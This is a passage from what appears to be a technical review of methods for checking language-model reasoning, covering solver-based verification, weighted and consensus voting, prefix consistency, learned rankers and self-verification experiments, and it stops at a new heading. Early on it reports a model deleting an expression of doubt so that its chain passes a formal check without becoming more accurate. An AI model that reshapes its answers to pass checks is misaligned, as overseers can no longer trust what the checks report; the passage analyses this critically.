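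Many more chains passed. The model got two more answers right on BioASQ and five more on SARA, but about seven fewer on ProofWriter. REFLEX had the same problem.

A chain can become easier to verify without becoming more accurate. One SARA chain failed because it included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's formulas can't express "might". The model deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The remark may have been unnecessary, but a method that can't translate expressions of doubt favors chains that leave them out.

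Passing chains were also somewhat better training material. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 1,200 chains written by Claude. The model scored 47.3% on ProofWriter and 78.5% on BioASQ when trained on randomly chosen chains, and 51.1% and 79.7% when trained on chains that had passed. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to passing chains having correct answers more often. However, every ProofWriter question in the test was either true or false, so 51.1% is about what random guessing would score.

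They then trained the model further on about 900 pairs of chains, where one chain in each pair had passed and the other had failed. This raised the share of passing chains by around four points on both test sets, while accuracy changed by less than one point.

### VERGE and its panel of judges

Many claims don't translate well into formal logic. "The painting is beautiful" can become a formula, but a solver can't do anything useful with it. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends only some claims to the solver, Z3. A language model splits an answer into claims and sorts them by type. Claims about logic, numbers and time go to Z3, while vague claims, statements of probability and common-sense claims go to a panel of language-model judges. On a test with 54 claims, including tricky ones such as "the team gave 110% effort", the sorting was 94% accurate.

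VERGE also checks its translations. The language model translates each claim three times, and the solver tests whether the formulas are logically equivalent. If at least two are, VERGE accepts that translation. This is majority voting applied to formulas, so it fails if the model mistranslates a claim the same way each time.

A claim scores 1.0 if it follows from the context, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if the context merely allows it, and 0 if it contradicts the context. With $\bar{S}$ as the average over all the claims and $\sigma$ as their standard deviation, the score of the whole answer is

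$$\bar{S} \cdot \max\left(0.5,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\bar{S} + 0.01}\right)$$

An answer with four proven claims and one contradiction has an average of 0.8 but a final score of about 0.41. VERGE accepts an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are consistent with one another. An answer scores 0.9 if the judges support all its claims, so VERGE can accept it even if the solver has proved none of them.

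If the claims are inconsistent, VERGE searches for a small set of claims whose removal would make the rest consistent, and prompts the model to revise those. Trying every possible set would take about a million solver calls for 20 claims, so VERGE uses a shortcut that takes only 20 calls. It goes through the claims from highest to lowest confidence and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept.

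VERGE doesn't always select the smallest set of claims to revise. Suppose an answer claims that a meeting is on Monday (confidence 0.9), on the day before Wednesday (0.8), and on Tuesday (0.7). VERGE keeps the Monday claim and flags the other two for revision, although changing the Monday claim alone would be enough. A weighted MaxSAT solver would drop the Monday claim, because the other two have a combined weight of 1.5.

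Singh and colleagues tested VERGE on six sets of difficult reasoning problems. These are the accuracies in per cent with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. In the middle column, the judges handled every claim without a solver.

| Test set | Majority voting, 3 chains | VERGE without the solver | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 35.5 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter | 65.6 | 75.8 | 89.9 |
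| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 77.8 | 70.2 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 88.7 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 41.8 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

Voting used only three chains, while VERGE translates and judges every claim in up to three rounds, so the two didn't use the same amount of computing. The middle column better shows what the solver contributes. The solver adds about 21 points on ZebraLogic, where a solution has to satisfy many exact conditions at once. On FOLIO, VERGE beats voting by 49 points, but only 4 of those come from the solver. Voting's FOLIO score is also suspiciously low, since guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%.

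The results with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, are even harder to attribute to formal proofs. Only about 30% of its translations were valid code, and Singh and colleagues compare the solver at this level to a spell-checker. Yet VERGE scored 89.2% on FOLIO with this model, more than with the larger one. The larger models produced valid code in over 90% of their translations, but valid code can still have the wrong meaning. Singh and colleagues warn that the solver may then prove a different statement from the one in the answer, and call such results "verified hallucinations".

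### Disproved steps in chains with correct answers

A wrong translation can also make a correct step look false. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to check their own steps with a solver while reasoning. To motivate this, it reports that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers and 52.4% of the steps in chains with wrong ones. The paper presents this as evidence that models often reach correct answers by unsound reasoning, but some of the disproved steps may have been correct and mistranslated. It doesn't report having people check any of them, and it doesn't name the model or tasks behind the figures.

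In principle, translation errors could account for the whole 39.3%. Let $f$ be the share of steps that are really false and $a$ the share of true steps that the check disproves by mistake. If it also disproves every false step, the total share of disproved steps is

$$f + (1 - f)\,a$$

If the chains with correct answers contain no false steps, $a$ is 0.393. If that value also holds for the chains with wrong answers, the formula gives 0.524 when about 22% of their steps are false, which is quite plausible. The figures fit equally well with perfect translations and many false steps, so we can't use them to decide which explanation is right.

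Other results in the paper suggest that translation matters a lot. To produce training data, Cao and colleagues had a language model turn reasoning into short programs and predict their output. They compared three translators on a sample of 103 chains and discarded a translation if the match wasn't close enough. Although the reasoning was the same for all three, they discarded 22% of the translations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% of those by Qwen3-235B and 46% of those by DeepSeek-V3.2.

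The paper also gives an example where the formal check was meaningless. The problem asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. The model answered 81 and wrote a program to verify this. The program tested an equation unrelated to the problem and printed "DISPROVED", as it would have if the model had answered 27. The model ignored the result and kept its wrong answer.

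The model can also misinterpret the solver's output. In one of the paper's programs, the model counts a step as proved if the solver finds values that satisfy the equations. Another program searches for a counterexample, so the model counts the step as proved if the solver finds no such values. Both approaches can be correct, but a model that confuses them will label true steps as disproved.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with what people find when they read solutions. If each step independently had a 39.3% chance of being false, about 92% of five-step chains would contain a false step. But among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues' experts rarely found errors when the problems were school-level, and found them in only about half when the problems were olympiad-level. Real errors probably cluster in some chains, which would lower the 92%, but if the chains are equally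 long, at least 39.3% of them must still contain a false step. So unless the unnamed tasks were very hard, much of the 39.3% is probably translation error or steps the model never relied on, such as abandoned guesses.

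## Weighted voting compared with plain majority voting

VeriCoT and Veracity Search judge individual steps, but a score for each whole solution is enough for choosing an answer. Majority voting gives every solution one vote. A weighted vote gives solution $i$ a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

LOVER used weights of this kind and scored 2 to 9 points higher than plain majority voting on GSM8K. Two studies from 2026 tried other weights on newer models, and their average gains were well under one point.

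One reason is that weights rarely change the result. As with LOVER (sum), a minority answer wins only if its solutions have a much higher average weight than the others, so the weights would have to separate right solutions from wrong ones very well.

### Counting how many chains contain each step

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, give more weight to an answer if the chains behind it share steps as well as a conclusion. They sample 12 chains per question, three from each of four small open models. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, splits each chain into steps and records each step's premises (the earlier steps it relies on). The method then groups similarly worded steps from different chains, and the larger model confirms which ones make the same claim. This merges the 12 chains into one graph.

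A fact with no premises gets a weight equal to the share of chains that state it. For any other step $c$, the weight is

$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \cdot \max_h \phi(h), \qquad \phi(h) = \frac{1}{|P_h|} \sum_{p \in P_h} W(p)$$

Here $\alpha(c)$ is the share of chains that state the step. Different chains may derive the same step from different premises, so each $h$ stands for one set of premises $P_h$, and its strength $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of those premises. The step's weight is $\alpha(c)$ multiplied by the strength of its strongest set. In the paper's example, 8 of 12 chains state a step, and its two sets of premises have strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, so its weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The method calculates weights from the facts up to the final answers, then selects the answer with the highest weight.

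The formula uses the structure of the reasoning but doesn't check its logical consistency, so two contradictory steps can both have high weights. Averaging the premises also lets a well-supported premise make up for a poorly supported one. If a conclusion needs two premises, and one appears in all 12 chains but the other in only a single chain, the pair still has a strength of 0.54. But the conclusion loses its support if either premise is false.

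In one question about tax law, the 12 chains split 6–6. Both sides started from the same facts, but the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two chains. The steps behind the right answer had more support, so weighted voting chose it. In another question, the vote was 8–4 for the wrong answer because the majority had confused the roles of two relatives, Alice and Bob. The other four chains had the relationship right, but weighted voting still chose the majority's answer. An answer's own $\alpha$ is its share of the vote, so the method starts from the vote count and can overturn only a narrow lead.

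### A gain that comes from tied votes

Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, logic and reasoning about stories, with three runs per question. The method got 69.4% right, compared with 69.0% for majority voting on the same chains, but used 4.1 times as many tokens. Out of 4,857 answers, it corrected 110 that voting got wrong and made errors on 91 that voting got right. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

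The results depend on how close the vote was. In this table, the lead is the difference between the vote shares of the two most common answers, and the accuracies are in per cent:

| Lead | Number of answers | Majority voting | Reasoning Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tie) | 257 | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| Under 25 points | 659 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| 25 to 50 points | 822 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| 50 points or more | 1,954 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
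| Unanimous | 1,165 | 87.4 | 87.4 |

On tied votes, weighted voting got about 22 more answers right than plain majority voting. Its total gain was 19, so ties account for all of it, and weighted voting did slightly worse on the other questions. Plain voting settles ties at random, so any tie-breaker with a little information should beat it. Ties also get rarer as more chains are sampled. In one run, 13.5% of votes were tied with 4 chains per question and 5.4% with 12.

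Spending the extra tokens on more chains might have worked just as well. The tokens used for one merged graph would be enough to sample about 50 chains and count their answers. In the same run, voting's accuracy rose from 67.4% with 4 chains to 68.3% with 8 and 68.9% with 12, and it may not have reached its limit. The paper doesn't test voting with an equal number of tokens. Its token count also understates the difference in compute, because the larger model processes about three quarters of the tokens.

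The method needs that larger model. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 extracted and merged the steps instead, accuracy in this run fell from 69.9% to 68.3%, slightly below plain majority voting. FactReasoner had the same weakness. The experiments also omit the obvious comparison with Qwen3.8-27B answering the questions itself.

The method seems to help on some kinds of question. In law, science and medicine, it corrected 58 answers and spoiled 33. On the stories it corrected 45 and spoiled 45, and on the logic benchmark FOLIO it corrected 7 and spoiled 13. Parulekar and colleagues explain that correct chains about law or medicine tend to cite the same rules and facts, while there are often several good ways to reason about a story. In 9 of the 13 answers spoiled on FOLIO, the premises leave the conclusion open. There are many ways to argue for "uncertain", so the steps in those chains don't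 merge, and the method treats this variety as weak support.

The paper states that "support is corroboration, not verification." An error that several models share gains weight just as a correct step does. In one medical question, six chains included a step that misnamed a birth defect, although the final answer was right.

The graph may be more useful to people who have to check an answer. Eighteen students looked for the main reason behind the majority answer and the point where the other chains diverged from it. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph and 5.1 minutes with the 12 chains and a vote tally. They were right 82% of the time in both cases.

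Shared steps can also be used to write a new chain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, discard steps with unusual wording from five chains, merge the rest into a graph, and have the model write a fresh solution from it. This method, CRAFT, beat majority voting in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, once by more than 25 points. But agreement between chains explains only part of that improvement. In four of the eight combinations, CRAFT beat voting by 7 to 24 points even when it started from a single chain, with no others to compare. Only these four used an extra processing step, specific to the type of problem, after the rewriting. In the other four, CRAFT with one chain did no better than voting overall, and using five chains added 2 to 6 points. That is a better result for shared steps than the one in *Reasoning Consensus*, although CRAFT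 gets its answer from new reasoning instead of a vote. Ling and colleagues also warn that consensus can amplify errors on hard problems where many chains contain the same faulty reasoning.

### The collision index

How much shared errors hurt a vote depends on whether the wrong answers match. Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

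$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose three of eight samples are correct, three wrongly answer 12, and two wrongly answer 15. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 8/20 = 0.4, and the correct answer ties with 12 at three votes each. If all five wrong samples gave the same answer, the index would be 1 and the correct answer would lose 5–3. If they all gave different answers, the index would be 0 and the correct answer would win with three votes to one for each of the others.

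Althoubi collected 74,944 samples, eight from each of eight models on each of 1,171 problems. Two sizes of Qwen3 each counted as two models, one with reasoning on and one with it off. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten Qwen3 comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13.

Harder problems could explain the rise in the index. Reasoning makes a model wrong less often, so the problems it still gets wrong are probably harder, and hard problems might have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index still rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few problems left. It also rose on multiple-choice questions, where the set of possible wrong answers is the same in both modes.

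Turning reasoning on also reduced the average share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

The two effects seem to roughly cancel. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both the four reasoning models and the four other models.

### Errors that appear in every sample

The worst case for any vote is a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that larger models make far fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but about as many repeated errors, or more. All four types of error detection they tested had trouble with repeated errors.

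Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question. A detector that measures how much the answers differ in meaning had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 for repeated errors, slightly worse than guessing. This is expected because the detector can't distinguish a question with 15 identical wrong answers from one the model always gets right.

Neither weights nor rules about final answers can correct such an error, because every vote goes to the same answer.

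Outside evidence can help detect a model's repeated errors. Tan and colleagues observed that different models often repeat different errors, so they trained a probe that also reads a second model's hidden states. It detected repeated errors much better in three model families. However, the probe only identifies suspect answers, and someone still has to find the right ones.

Using a second model also leaves some errors undetected. In *Reasoning Consensus*, all 12 chains, drawn from four different models, agreed in 1,165 cases, and 12.6% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of these errors, but probably not all.

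### The test of 280 combinations

Althoubi then tested whether weighting the votes would help. The study used seven kinds of weight, with eight models and five benchmarks, which gives 280 combinations. Six of the weights were single signals, one from each of these families:

- probes that read hidden states or use the model's own verdict on its answer
- the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities
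- the log-probability of the text
- the length of the solution
- agreement among the samples
- the number of hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "wait"

The seventh was a combination of these six, fitted on MATH-500 with known answers.

None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 we would expect if the weights had no effect.

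The weights may still have helped slightly. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. On the other 1,010 or so, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If plain voting was right in the other 43.7% of these disagreements, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points overall. A gain that small would hardly be worth having, and no test on a benchmark of 83 to 500 problems could reliably detect it.

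In 40 of the 280 combinations, weighted voting could not beat plain majority voting because each solution's weight was the share of samples that agreed with it. The most common answer then has both the most votes and the highest weight per vote, so it always wins.

Several of the signals predicted which answers were right when the test pooled answers to different problems. Length alone had an AUC of up to 0.965 on one set of competition problems. But models write more when a problem is hard, so a long solution mostly indicates a hard problem. If all eight solutions to a problem are long, their weights are nearly equal, and the weighted vote is close to a plain vote. The probe that Bulut tested had the same limitation.

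None of the seven kinds of weight used logical rules between claims or compared the intermediate claims of different solutions, so the verdict doesn't extend to LOVER or *Reasoning Consensus*. Althoubi also notes that the study didn't cover methods that discard low-scoring solutions before the vote, and it used only eight samples per problem. The study does give some reason to doubt that hidden states alone would be enough to beat majority voting. LOVER also reads hidden states, so if it can beat voting on these models, its advantage would probably have to come from the rules it uses in training.

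### Rewriting the end of each chain

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) set vote weights by cutting each chain of thought off after three quarters of its length, having the model write the rest again, and comparing the two answers. If the answers match, that answer gets a full vote; otherwise each gets a reduced vote of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the version of the method.

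Weighted voting works because models reproduce their right answers more often than their wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. On AIME 2025, the figures were 96% and 62%. Models still reproduce many wrong answers, presumably because the mistake is already in the part of the reasoning chain that the method keeps. But all five models tested reproduced right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones on all four benchmarks.

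Iwase and colleagues prove when this is enough to overturn a majority, for the simple case of one right and one wrong answer. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a sample is right, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the probabilities that a right and a wrong answer come back. When the two answers in a pair differ, each gets the same reduced vote, and these votes cancel out. Only the matching pairs matter, so with enough samples the right answer wins if

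$$\pi\, r_C > (1 - \pi)\, r_W, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

If right answers produce matching pairs at a rate of 0.66 and wrong answers at 0.22, the right answer wins the weighted vote when it appears in more than a quarter of the samples. For example, if a model is right 30% of the time, a sample gives a right answer with a matching pair with probability 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.20, and a wrong answer with a matching pair with probability 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.15. The right answer therefore wins the weighted vote, although it would lose a plain vote by a wide margin.

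Weighted voting has a smaller advantage on the hardest problems. The rates above are averages. On problems the model gets right less often, the rate for right answers is lower, while the rate for wrong answers is about the same. The condition is therefore hardest to meet on the problems where plain voting performs worst.

Iwase and colleagues' main result concerns how many tokens each method needs to reach voting's plateau, the accuracy at which more samples stop helping. Their method needed up to 21 times fewer tokens than voting, and the median saving over the 20 combinations was a factor of 4.6. These figures include the tokens for the rewritten endings.

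The largest savings mostly come from reaching the last bit of accuracy. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B was right 33.8% of the time with one sample, and majority voting levelled off at 50.0%. To achieve 90% of that gain, majority voting needed about 107,000 tokens per problem, and weighted voting needed about half as many. To achieve 99% of the gain, which is only 1.5 percentage points more accuracy, majority voting needed 2.5 million tokens, and weighted voting needed about a twentieth of that. Some of the saving is possible without weights. A simple rule that stops sampling once one answer has a clear lead reached the 99% target with 29% of the tokens that ordinary majority voting used.

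Accuracy also improved, but the gains varied. With 5 million tokens per problem, the version with a reduced vote of 1/4 scored 50.3% in this setting, about the same as voting's plateau. With Ministral3-14B, a weaker model, it scored 61.6% on AIME 2025, while voting levelled off at 57.6%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem. The paper's very small error margins reflect only the random choice of samples, not how the result would change with other problems. The method had little or no benefit for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single sample was already right 90% of the time.

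### A ranker trained on correct answers

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, train a small ranking model on questions with known answers. It scores each candidate answer by five features:

- the length of the answer
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- how well the least relevant step in each chain fits the rest of that chain
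- how many similar points the chains with this answer pass through at about the same stage

The last feature resembles the shared steps in *Reasoning Consensus*, but the ranker learns from data how much it should count.

With 10 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B, the ranker was as accurate as voting with 35 samples on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things from Wikipedia. It matched voting with 20 samples on HotpotQA and with 14 on MATH-500. When both methods had 99 samples, the ranker was more accurate by 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50% to 53.4% would count as 6.8%. Unlike the token savings, these gains can't be due to voting having too few samples, because on each benchmark the ranker with 99 samples was more accurate than voting with any number of samples up to 99.

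On the two question-answering sets, removing a single feature hurt performance most when that feature was the answer's length or its distance from the average meaning. Both features describe the answer's wording more than the reasoning behind it. A plain vote can split between two phrasings of the same answer, so part of the gain from weighted voting may come from handling such splits better. This explanation would also fit the smaller gain on MATH-500, where answers are usually numbers or short formulas.

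The ranker needs training on labelled questions similar to the ones it will be used on. When Marina and colleagues trained it on one of the question-answering sets and tested it on MATH-500, its accuracy dropped substantially. They tested only two small models, so it is unclear how well the ranker would work with stronger ones.

### Whether the results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the weights use different sources of information. Althoubi's seven weights were all by-products of output the model had already produced. Prefix consistency draws new samples and lets the new answers vote, so an answer missing from the original samples can win. The ranker has learned from correct answers what a right answer tends to look like. The by-products could therefore contain almost no useful information while the other two methods still work.

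Iwase and colleagues' results were similar to Althoubi's. They compared prefix consistency with several signals that take less computation, including P(True) and measures of token probability, and measured only how well each signal separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The signals that take less computation often had an AUC close to 0.5 on the harder benchmarks, and with Ministral3-14B most were below 0.5. Prefix consistency had the highest AUC in 15 of the 20 combinations, usually around 0.7. However, token probabilities beat plain voting in a few settings, such as GPT-OSS-120B on a recent mathematics competition, so the two studies don't agree entirely.

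The ranker is more directly comparable with Althoubi's seventh weight, which was also a combination of signals fitted with correct answers. Both studies suggest that a learned combination carries over poorly to new kinds of question. Althoubi fitted the weight on MATH-500 and mostly tested it on other benchmarks, where it predicted correctness no better than agreement alone. Marina and colleagues got their main results on new questions from the same dataset as the training questions, and had trouble when they moved the ranker to mathematics. The studies still differ on MATH-500, where the ranker beat voting and Althoubi's weights made no significant difference. Marina and colleagues had 99 samples per problem from a weaker model, which left more errors to correct.

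*Reasoning Consensus* used four times as many tokens as majority voting for almost the same accuracy, while prefix consistency often matched voting's accuracy with far fewer tokens. These results don't show which of the two methods would be more accurate with the same number of tokens, because *Reasoning Consensus* had only 12 chains per question and used different models and benchmarks.

None of these experiments trained the weights using the rule that two different answers can't both be right. LOVER does, but its gains over voting come from tests on small models released in 2024, with ten solutions per question. A fair test would give plain voting as much computing time as LOVER needs to write the solutions and read each one twice.

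## Experiments on models checking their own solutions

Prefix consistency tests a solution by having the model write part of it again. A more direct approach is to have the model look for mistakes in its own solution and correct them. Many researchers expected this to work because checking is often easier than solving. For example, a sudoku can take half an hour to fill in but only a minute to check.

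Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that the models of the time were usually bad at checking their own solutions. Work from 2026 has improved on those results, mostly with small and medium-sized open models.

### Revising without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that two encouraging earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. If the first answer was right, the model never got a chance to spoil it. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. These are the accuracies in per cent:

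| Model | Test set | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains in the fourth column aren't good evidence of self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the options not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to its actual score, and GPT-4 to 91%, well above its actual score.

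Revising is especially risky for a model that is usually right. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K questions right at the first attempt, which left nine answers to fix. Even if it had fixed all nine, changing 5% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain.

The prompt caused some of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a neutral prompt, it got only one fewer question right out of 200 on each test set after two rounds of revision. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K even with the neutral prompt.

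In another experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated by reading and criticising each other's answers. After two rounds and nine responses in total, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

### GPT-4 compared with a reliable checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles whose solutions a program can check perfectly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours each point in a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

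GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program checked the solution, and the only feedback GPT-4 received was that its answer was wrong. The last two columns show results from 15 separate attempts without feedback. Each figure is the percentage of the 100 puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Program picks from 15 | Majority vote of 15 |
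|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Checking a graph colouring takes only a short loop over the links, but GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques cited many links that didn't exist. It judged 72.4% of 500 colourings correctly, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting all of them.

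To see when a checker's approval is good evidence, let $p$ be the share of solutions that are right, $t$ the share of right solutions that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

This is higher than $p$ only if $t$ is higher than $f$. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 84.5% of right plans and 18.6% of wrong ones, so 75% of the plans it accepted would be right, compared with 40% of all plans. In graph colouring, it accepted 4.2% of right solutions and 6.5% of wrong ones, so 11% of those it accepted would be right, compared with 16% of all solutions. However, the formula doesn't predict whether checking and retrying will help overall. GPT-4 also accepted right solutions more often than wrong ones in Game of 24 (79.3% against 10.4%) and Mystery Blocksworld (2.9% against 0.5%),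 but checking its own solutions slightly lowered its score on both. Each rejection led to another attempt, so a wrong solution could replace a right one that GPT-4 had rejected.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many attempts and having a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback hardly matters. That holds for three of the puzzles, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program pointed out the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

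### Checking each step against its premises

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried to make checking easier by breaking it into small pieces. They had GPT-3.5 number the facts in the question and note which facts and earlier steps each reasoning step used. The model then checked each step, seeing only the premises that step cited.

The tests used chains of thought for six sets of problems, mostly mathematical. For each set, people had sorted the chains into 50 sound and 50 flawed ones. When GPT-3.5 checked whole chains at once, it accepted 97% of the sound chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. With the new method, it accepted 85% of the sound chains and caught 54% of the flawed ones. Much of the improvement came from hiding irrelevant premises, since GPT-3.5 accepted only 66% of the sound chains and caught only 48% of the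 flawed ones when it checked each step with all the premises in view.

The method then used these checks to filter answers before a vote. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote ten chains and checked every step three times, taking the majority verdict. The method discarded any chain with a failed step and took a vote among the rest. Accuracy was slightly lower on all six datasets, by 0.1 to 1.0 points, than with a vote among all ten chains in the same format. On GSM8K, it fell from 87.1% to 86.0%.

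Ling and colleagues attribute much of this to the filter removing chains that had flawed reasoning but reached the right answer. In one such chain, the model correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but cited only one of the two facts it had used. Rejecting this chain makes sense if the goal is rigorous reasoning, but it removes a vote for the right answer. The filter also let through many flawed chains, so its benefit was too small to make up for the lost votes.

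### Why checking can fail when it should be easy

Unlike a program that checks a colouring, a language model can write a verdict without looking at every link. Stechly and colleagues argue that a task's theoretical difficulty may therefore have little effect on a model's performance. GPT-4's invented links fit this view but don't explain every failure.

A model checking a solution can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. GPT-3.5 had to work out how many pennies Melanie had, given that she started with 10 quarters and 17 pennies. It took "pennies" to mean an amount of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The step-by-step check missed the mistake. On simple addition and subtraction problems, checking each step ten times instead of once raised the share of flawed chains that GPT-3.5 caught from 38% to only 40%. If the missed errors had been random slips, a majority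 vote over ten checks should have caught many more of them, so most were probably errors that the model accepts nearly every time.

The judge can also accept a solution because it sounds plausible. The best evidence for this among the early experiments is that GPT-3.5 tended to approve whole reasoning chains whether or not they contained errors. However, a general bias toward answering "correct" would produce the same result.

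A model might also be worse at noticing errors in its own work than in others' work. None of the three early experiments compared the two. Wu and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, in which their models recognised inserted errors far more often than errors made by a copy of the same base model.

None of these explanations accounts for the opposite failure of rejecting right answers, which caused most of the drop in accuracy in the experiments by Huang and Stechly. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its work can lead it to abandon a good first answer. Some verdicts also didn't follow from the model's own calculations. When GPT-4 checked correct solutions to Game of 24, it calculated a result of 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct.

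### Training a model to judge solutions

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions to maths problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the reference answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for giving the right verdict on a solution, but never for solving a problem. Half of the training solutions were right and half were wrong, so a model that always gave the same verdict would be right only half the time.

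To test the result, the researchers had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The third column is for models trained the usual way, with rewards for solving problems.

| Size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
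| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training clearly helps the smallest model, which did worse than chance beforehand. Chen and colleagues emphasise that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. That is true of the two smaller models, but for the 7-billion-parameter model, training to solve problems and training to judge solutions gave almost the same result.

Unexpectedly, learning to judge also made the models better at solving. On six maths benchmarks, the largest model averaged 38.4% after learning only to judge and 38.9% after learning only to solve, and the version that learned to judge used about a quarter as many tokens.

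The improvement over majority voting was small. Chen and colleagues combined the vote with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own solutions. For the model trained to judge, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%, or six more questions, and gave one more correct answer out of 30 on AIME 2025. It made no difference on Minerva, another benchmark, where adding the verdicts had lowered accuracy by 3.6 points before training.

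Training needs reference answers, but the trained model can judge solutions without them. Chen and colleagues also left out every problem that the model got wrong in all eight attempts, because they expected little benefit from problems beyond its ability. The model therefore got no practice in recognising its most persistent errors, which are also the ones that voting can't correct.

### Finding the first wrong step

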